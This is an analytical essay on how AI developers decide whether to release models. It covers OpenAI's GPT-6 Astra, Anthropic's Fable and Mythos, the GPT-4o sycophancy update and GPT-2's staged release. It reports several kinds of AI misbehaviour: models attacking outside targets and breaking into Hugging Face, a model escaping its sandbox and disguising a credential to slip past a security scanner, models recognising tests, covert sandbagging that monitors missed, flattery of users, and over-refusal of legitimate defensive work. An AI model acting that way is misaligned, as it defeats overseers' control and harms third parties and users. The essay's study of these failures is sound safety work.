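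Both models ran without their production safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users wouldn't have seen a 56% rate. Astra's true rate could be higher than the zero observed, since even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a rate of about 1%. OpenAI also warned that the test covered only two planted services.

AISI got a less reassuring result when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated open-source projects, for example by contributing malicious code or inventing identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did this in 2 of 500 runs.

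On 28 September, AISI reported in a post that Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Clearer instructions made Astra about 30 times less likely to overstep, but many users will not write them. Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated, and AISI was still investigating how much this affected its behaviour.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the honeypot result, where Astra did far better than its predecessor. The two tests involve different temptations, and doing well on one evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. OpenAI included AISI's pre-launch figures in the system card, so it knew at release that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task. Releasing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it meant that OpenAI was relying heavily on monitoring and restricted access.

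### Restricting functions as well as users

OpenAI restricted Astra's release in two ways. For a few days, only a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, could use the model at all. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The restrictions on using Astra for hacking lasted longer. OpenAI first let a small group of testers use it for advanced security work, and planned to extend this to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

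The access tier makes a large difference to how many requests Astra completes. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a working demonstration that a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, in which defenders attack systems with the owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced hacking.

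OpenAI can also restrict particular accounts. If it assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would normally accept. This is more precise than withholding the whole model, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that some legitimate defensive work would suffer.

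Restricting access does little to stop a model from overstepping while it works for an honest user. OpenAI relies instead on a second system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. This system runs alongside Astra and doesn't approve each action first, so Astra can do some damage before the system intervenes. For some requests made through the API, the system can raise an alert but can't stop the work, because it can't link one request to the next. OpenAI estimated in August that its internal version of this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched.

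### Claude Opus 4: protection without an answer

Anthropic had handled an uncertain result differently in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not confirmed that the model could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier Claude models. It therefore released Opus 4 with the protections its policy required for models that could give such help, known as AI Safety Level 3. These included classifiers aimed at weapons questions and tighter security for the model's weights.

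A developer that applies stronger protections can launch without settling a question that might take months of laboratory studies, but only if those protections are ready. Anthropic had already written its Level 3 standard and could apply it on the day of the launch. OpenAI had no Critical standard, so it had to decide what protections were enough while Astra's release was on hold.

Applying protections as a precaution also leaves the developer with less reason to find out later whether the model needs them. If Opus 4 had been below the threshold, its protections would have refused some biologists' harmless questions for no benefit, and nobody would have known. A developer that applies protections provisionally should therefore set a date for reviewing whether they are needed.

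### One model, two names: Fable and Mythos

By 2026 Anthropic was regularly launching its strongest models as restricted releases. From April, Claude Mythos Preview was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. TechSpot reported that about 150 organisations received the model and found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. By early June there were roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

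On 9 June Anthropic released the next version as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Because a candidate includes its safeguards, the two are separate candidates, and a gate can pass one and restrict the other.

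Fable's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Fable notifies the user. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a worse answer, whereas an ordinary refusal would give them none. The switch to Opus happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists were affected much more often because most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus.

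Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards too broad in order to release the model sooner. It has since revised the biology safeguards and reports substantially fewer false alarms on the product page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Launching with strict safeguards and loosening them later is easier to justify than the reverse, because unnecessary refusals can be corrected the next day, unlike the damage from many successful cyberattacks.

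Anthropic can also lift one safeguard without lifting the others. Glasswing partners get a model without the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those against hacking. Someone who stole a virologist's account could then get help with dangerous biology, but the remaining safeguards would still block help with hacking a bank.

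The weak point of the arrangement is that Fable has all of Mythos's abilities, so anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden requests, would in effect have Mythos. Anthropic offered rewards for finding one, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them widely. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

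Splitting the model in two also does little about misbehaviour that no user asked for, since Anthropic expected Fable to be about as well aligned as Mythos.

### Does escalation just delay the release?

If a developer intends to release a model regardless of what the tests show, escalation can affect only the date and terms of the release. OpenAI gave some grounds for suspecting that it had this intention. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing some of its work on Astra "but would eventually release it". OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient three weeks later. Anthropic also said in April that it hoped to eventually offer Mythos-level abilities to all its users.

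But the terms matter a great deal. OpenAI launched Astra with new monitoring and withheld its most dangerous functions from most users, and Anthropic held Mythos-level abilities back from the public until it had better classifiers. A developer can also promise to release a model eventually and still wait a long time. Weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so even a model with a launch date may not be released.

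Still, a developer may respond to a serious concern with a promise, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI released the model and promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. It didn't specify the limit, so the promise may not stop standards from slipping a little with each release.

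To guard against releasing a model merely because people are tired of arguing, a developer could write down, when it escalates a case, which results would lead to a block. It could also set a deadline after which an unresolved case counts as blocked, so that releasing the model would require an active decision.

### Do the reviewers have enough time?

Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, but on only two of them could it run large numbers of tests with the model's reasoning visible. AISI reported that limited time had kept it from analysing in as much depth whether monitors could follow Astra's thinking. It measured abilities that might help Astra evade a monitor, but could not complete the tests of Astra acting as an agent, which would have shown more about whether Astra evades monitors in practice. AISI published its post on supply-chain attacks 25 days after the launch.

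How much a short test can find depends on how rare the problem is. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, 500 runs have a 39% chance of revealing it, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. Computers can finish 3,000 runs quickly, but it takes longer to design and build the right test and read enough of the results to understand them. An outside evaluator with three days can do little of this work.

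Competition makes it harder to ask for more time. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios. There is no evidence that this hurried OpenAI's decision, but reviewers who wanted another two weeks would have had to ask while rivals were launching updates.

OpenAI can reply that outsiders were only a small part of the effort. Its own staff had been attacking the safeguards for weeks, and one part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to more than 270 chips running for a month. These attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed, which real criminals can't. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added defences against them before launch. Testing of a hosted model also continues after release.

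This answer works well for the safeguards, where it is fairly clear when an attack has succeeded. It is weaker on how the model behaves when left alone, because that depends more on which situations the testers think of, and OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation gave very different impressions. A second team with different ideas would help more there than additional computing power. Giving outside evaluators a guaranteed minimum period, starting when the candidate is final, would delay OpenAI by days or weeks.

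### Can vetting keep a model restricted?

Restricted release assumes that the developer can tell who deserves access and keep everyone else out. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group on a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information hackers had taken from another company.

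The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. But checking the partners' credentials could not have kept the group out, because it got in through a supplier. The risk also grows with the number of partners. If each of 20 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. With 200 organisations, the chance is 87%.

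The best reply is that Anthropic hosts Mythos itself, so it can cut off an intruder, who would not have a copy of the model. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. A developer can also limit what approved users get, as OpenAI does, so that a thief can do less with a stolen account.

A developer can cut off an intruder only after noticing one, though. About two weeks after Mythos Preview's launch, the group reportedly still had access and had been using the model the whole time. Anthropic could reasonably have used early access to test its monitoring as well as the model, and waited to add partners until it could detect an uninvited user within hours.

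## How do unsafe models get through?

A false release can happen because the people deciding overrule a warning, the tests leave out an important situation, the developer ships an untested version, or the model behaves differently when tested. OpenAI provides an example of each, partly because it publishes a lot about its own mistakes. Of these examples, only the GPT-4o update is a public release that OpenAI has called the wrong decision. The long-running model was never generally released, and nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-6 Astra fell short of the company's safety standard.

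| Cause | Case | Evidence at the gate | What the evidence left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning overruled** | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test scores, satisfied users, uneasy experts | Any test for flattery |
| **Situation not tested** | Long-running internal model, 2026 | Tests designed for shorter tasks | Hours of unsupervised work |
| **Version not tested** | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Results for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Published safety results for Pro |
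| **Tests that may mislead** | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Much better behaviour than its predecessor's | Behaviour when the model does not suspect a test |

### GPT-4o: a warning overruled

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. The second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company knew before the launch.

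The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree too much.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had not told the testers to look for it,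 and some of them were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. If the training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, that would have looked like a success in the test.

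The experts' unease deserved more weight than it got. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and experts feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 17%. If users like flattering updates as much as good ones, their approval doesn't lower that figure. A 17% chance may not justify cancelling an update, but it justifies a few more days of testing. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update, but it could also have escalated the case and asked the experts exactly what felt wrong.

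The update also violated OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so much from the ones the company wanted. The tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to block launches. A model could therefore violate the Model Spec without failing any test that could stop its launch.

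The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the experts. A reader would conclude from it that OpenAI had misjudged its training. Only the second post-mortem disclosed that people inside the company had noticed something wrong before the launch. Willison (2025), a software blogger, had criticised the first as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

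In the second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

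OpenAI's new sycophancy tests appeared within months. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Early trials with real users suggested that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of scorer graded the tests, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the scorer. Better evidence that OpenAI changed its rules came in 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and overstepping, behavioural faults that involved no malicious user.

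### The long-running model: a situation nobody tested

In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had run its usual tests before its staff used the model, but they did not reveal how it would behave when something got in its way. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that restricts what a model can do, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

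In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's rules called for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its entry, so a test that ended after half an hour would have missed the escape.

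In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It disclosed this workaround both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not, so a test or monitor that judges one action at a time can approve every step.

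OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

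That result is encouraging but limited. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine if it had not timed out, so its low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may not try the same thing twice, because its behaviour is partly random and the replay does not reproduce the original situation perfectly. A replay without an incident may therefore provide little evidence about the safeguards.

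OpenAI sees the episode as support for starting with limited, monitored use. That is a reasonable view, since staff found the problems before any customer had the model. But the model reached a public website from inside that limited deployment, so the limits had partly failed. The monitoring was also incomplete. It covered employees' coding sessions and many training runs, but not every test and training run in which Astra used tools. OpenAI extended it to all of those only after models under test had broken into Hugging Face.

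### GPT-5.4 Pro: the same model with a different setting

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult work. The system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous uses, including biological research, and that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released it without any safety tests. They had found the same gap in GPT-5.2 Pro by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology test on the wrong version and noticed how well it did.

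Readers soon pointed out that Pro was probably not a separate model. It seems to run the ordinary model several times in parallel and select the best result. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post, adding that the gap went back at least to o3-pro and that others had noticed it before them. One reader suggested that OpenAI considers Pro safe if the underlying model is safe, because the tests of that model should already allow for what malicious users might build around it. Another replied that OpenAI should measure the whole system.

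OpenAI did explain its position for earlier and later models. In the GPT-5 card, it called the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not rerun those tests. The exception was biology, where the model was close to the High threshold and OpenAI tested Pro separately. Seven weeks after the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeated the general rule and reserved separate tests for cases where the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Skipping most tests for Pro was therefore a policy rather than an oversight. Mahajan and the co-author said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not run a full set of tests on GPT-5.4 Pro internally, but OpenAI has not made that information public, so their claim is unconfirmed.

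Whether the ordinary model is a good proxy depends on the test. Suppose Tern 2 solves a difficult virology problem in 20% of attempts, and its Pro setting makes eight independent attempts and selects one answer. The chance that at least one attempt is right is 83%, so Pro is far more capable than the ordinary model if it is good at recognising the right answer. Safeguards can weaken in the same way, because a dangerous request gets eight chances to succeed, and a selector that favours complete and helpful answers might choose the one attempt that complied.

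In safety tests, a model can probably stand in for its Pro version if it is far below every threshold, but not if it is just below one. OpenAI's exception for GPT-5 followed this logic. The original charge against GPT-5.4 Pro was too strong, and even the people who made it thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also protect Pro. But Pro is still a separate candidate for release because its settings differ. OpenAI could have settled most of the dispute with a sentence in the GPT-5.4 card saying which tests it had repeated for Pro, and why.

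### GPT-6 Astra: a model that recognises tests

To predict how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo Research's tests, which placed Astra in situations designed to tempt it into deception, it showed such suspicion in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

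These figures count only the suspicions that Astra wrote down. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, pointed out that the true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. AISI estimated that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about half an hour. For Sol, the figure was under four minutes.

OpenAI accepts that a model's reasoning about how it will be graded affects what a test result means. In Astra's system card, it likens tests where this happens to contaminated tests, which the model has already seen in training. Just as a model can score well on a contaminated test without having the skill being tested, a model that realises it is being tested may behave well without being safe.

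A pass can lose much of its value if unsafe models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The table shows the effect for a model with a 20% chance of being unsafe and a test that normally passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones.

| How often an unsafe model recognises the test | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 10% | 3% |
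| **Half the time** | 55% | 13% |
| **Always** | 100% | 21% |

In the bottom row, the developer has spent time and money on the test and learned nothing from it. Running it on more prompts helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests, and the prompts with the most obvious temptations are probably the easiest to recognise.

This was central to the argument about Astra's release. On its launch page, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model" and cited the honeypot test, in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Transformer called both the claim and the launch irresponsible. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, who was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to about zero. He said this suggested that OpenAI had masked particular symptoms without curing the cause.

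On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the system card to say that it had not built training exercises to match the honeypot test, although its training does penalise cheating in general. It also said that it had written several of the other tests after training was complete. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI trained Astra to pass, but it doesn't rule out that Astra behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

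OpenAI's best evidence on that point comes from a simulation of ordinary coding work, where a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The improvement should have shrunk if Astra's good behaviour had depended on suspicions it wrote down. Unwritten suspicions could still explain some of the improvement, but OpenAI has better support for the claim that misbehaviour halved on realistic tasks than for the stronger claim of a perfect score on a staged one.

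Recognising a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulated exercises only because it thought nobody could get hurt, the results exaggerate the danger. AISI warned against relying on this explanation. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped.

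### Scores that are too low

Capability tests have a different weakness, since a model can get a low score by not trying. The simplest form of this is refusing to answer, which is easy to see. On a biology test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, partly because it refused many questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This correction would not work for deliberate wrong answers, because they look like honest mistakes.

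Astra can give deliberately wrong answers when told to. In OpenAI's experiments, this instruction lowered its accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, whereas the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

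None of this shows that Astra underperforms without being prompted to. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none. But Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. That is one employee's impression, although the GPT-4o case is a reason not to dismiss it.

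Underperformance on tests matters most when a decision depends on a low score. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, so underperformance can't have made that rating too low. But it rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and those two ratings could be too low if Astra wasn't trying.

### Limiting the damage

Since some unsafe models will get through, a developer needs to notice the mistake and reverse it. OpenAI did this fairly quickly with an update to GPT-4o. It began the rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday. It monitored use over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days, in a product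 with 500 million weekly users.

A slower rollout of GPT-4o's update might have limited the harm, but OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, who liked it. Releasing a model in stages gives staff time to find a fault, but they will waste that time if they watch only the measure they wrongly trusted before. Releasing the update to 1% of users for a week while a few people read conversations for signs of flattery would probably have achieved more than another month of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

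The system prompt was the fastest thing to change. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original one, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI later noted that a new prompt has less effect on a model than further training, so changing it is mainly a temporary fix until a full rollback.

A rollback also requires an earlier version that is safe enough to go back to. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o. If Astra had turned out to be unsafe, the obvious replacement was Sol, but Sol had done worse on most of the alignment tests and might have been unsafe too. A developer should therefore decide before a launch which version it would return to, and keep that version ready to run.

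Monitoring determines how soon the response to an unsafe model starts. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage coding work, a monitor designed for the experiment, with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions, caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable at judging urgency, and sometimes gave an attempt too low a priority to page the security team. In a real incident, that could have delayed the response by hours.

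A released model needs new tests whenever it is changed, even to fix a fault. The GPT-4o update went wrong because of a combination of changes that had each seemed harmless, and OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Five changes can be combined in 26 ways, and no developer will test them all, but it can test the combination it is about to ship.

These measures work best when harm builds up gradually. The flattery did harm in one conversation after another, so withdrawing the update after one day instead of five would have prevented roughly four-fifths of it. The measures help much less when a single action is enough to cause the harm. After the long-running model published its contest entry, OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The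 entry contained only a better way to train a small model, but OpenAI would have been just as late if it had contained a password or a working cyberattack.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor the copies or take them back. If a new test reveals a fault, the developer can only warn people, who can keep using the model. OpenAI released Astra despite doubts about its tests, relying partly on monitoring to compensate. It could not have used monitoring to justify publishing Astra's weights.

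## When does a gate hold back a model that was safe enough?

Nobody uses a model that a gate has wrongly blocked, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, and the people it would have helped seldom know what they missed. After the bad GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI could read the conversations in which the model flattered users and count the days until it withdrew the model.

Suppose a developer blocks ten candidate models, four of which would have caused serious harm. The public sees no harm from any of the ten. A critic can then call every block needless, the developer can claim to have prevented ten disasters, and neither has evidence against the other.

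A blocked model that is later released without causing harm wasn't necessarily safe enough, because "safe enough" is a claim about risk. A model with a 10% chance of contributing to a disaster would fail almost any sensible standard, but nine times out of ten no such disaster would follow its release. If the developer blocks such a model and later releases it anyway, the block will probably look like a mistake even though it was correct.

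### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs in many styles. It declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles and fake or abusive social media posts. The fear came partly from staff trying the model out. In Shevlane's interview-based study *Artefacts of Intelligence*, one senior employee described sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and realising how good the model had become.

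OpenAI eventually published four versions of GPT-2, each with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the last. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI used the time between releases to study risks and benefits.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported around that time |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | 124 million | Fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
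| **May** | 355 million | A first method for detecting GPT-2's text, and sample outputs for other researchers |
| **August** | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| **November** | 1.5 billion (full version) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so OpenAI judged that the full model added little.

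The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had mostly been watching how people used the smaller versions, having not yet published the full one, and because machine-written text is hard to spot. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If it also flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in every 1,000 posts, then out of 100,000 posts it would flag 95 by GPT-2 and 4,995 by people. Fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

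People disagreed about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 from the start. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for media attention, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm, even if this model was not especially risky. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* partly agreed with the critics, describing GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power.

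Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage accepted that publishing GPT-2 at once would probably have turned out fine, but he did not accept that this made it the responsible choice given what OpenAI knew in February 2019. He also worried that the company's new account shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to stop a release, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

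Brundage is right that a decision should be judged on the information available at the time. Whether the precaution's benefits outweighed its drawbacks is a separate question. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, estimating that it took four to seven months before an attacker could download something similar to the full model. Several companies, including Hugging Face, held back their own versions. But two graduate students at Brown University published a replica in August, and Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. For roughly the last ten weeks, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere. It kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

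Withholding the full GPT-2 model mainly hurt people working on defences. Rowan Zellers, who led the team behind a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that withholding it was the biggest danger, because researchers could not prepare for attackers' models without studying one. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, made the same complaint in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI reduced this harm by giving four research institutions access to the full model. Ordinary users lost less, since the smaller versions were already good enough for uses such as completing code.

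On balance, the first few months of the delay in releasing GPT-2 look like a reasonable precaution, but the last ten weeks look mostly unnecessary. It is unclear whether the delay was a false block in the strict sense, because OpenAI had not set a standard for releasing the model. Some of its staff also wanted to practise for more dangerous models, which is a legitimate aim, but a developer could use it to justify blocking almost any model.

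Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive, how widespread they will be and how severe. Willison (2024) quoted Clark's essay in *GPT-2 five years later* and noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. A developer can be right about the kind of harm and still block a model years too early.

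Anthropic had firmer evidence for withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2, where the dispute was largely about forecasts. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Mythos produced 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's decision was needless has to account for those results.

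### Defenders who can't get help

In 2019, Hugging Face followed OpenAI's lead by not releasing a bigger model until OpenAI did. In July 2026, safeguards on other developers' models held up its own work. Its staff were investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models and submitted the attack logs to hosted frontier models, but the safeguards blocked the requests. The logs contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

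Safeguards on a stronger model still deny attackers whatever it can do beyond the open ones. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, therefore went too far when he concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*). Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, which is easier for a company that hosts AI models than for a small hospital.

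Refusals like these come from models that have already passed a gate. But the gate determines how strict the safeguards must be, so a wrongful refusal affects one user much as a false block affects everyone.

It is usually hard to tell how many refusals are wrongful. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, avoided this problem by using 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. These figures count vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals, so outright refusals were less common.

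Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from those requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim permission. Attackers could easily get past the models if claiming permission were enough, so it makes more sense to check a user's identity outside the conversation, as OpenAI does for Daybreak Blue.

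That check helps only the people who have been through it. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Defenders outside the first group of testers had to wait for help with advanced security work. Such a wait can matter a great deal to an organisation outside the programme, judging by the more than 10,000 critical flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview.

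### Ordinary work that stops

OpenAI's warning also covered work with no obvious connection to security, particularly long-running agent tasks. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops. Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted by mistake because the monitor has more chances to be wrong. A monitor that wrongly intervenes once in every 10,000 steps will interrupt about 0.5% of 50-step tasks, but 18% of 2,000-step tasks.

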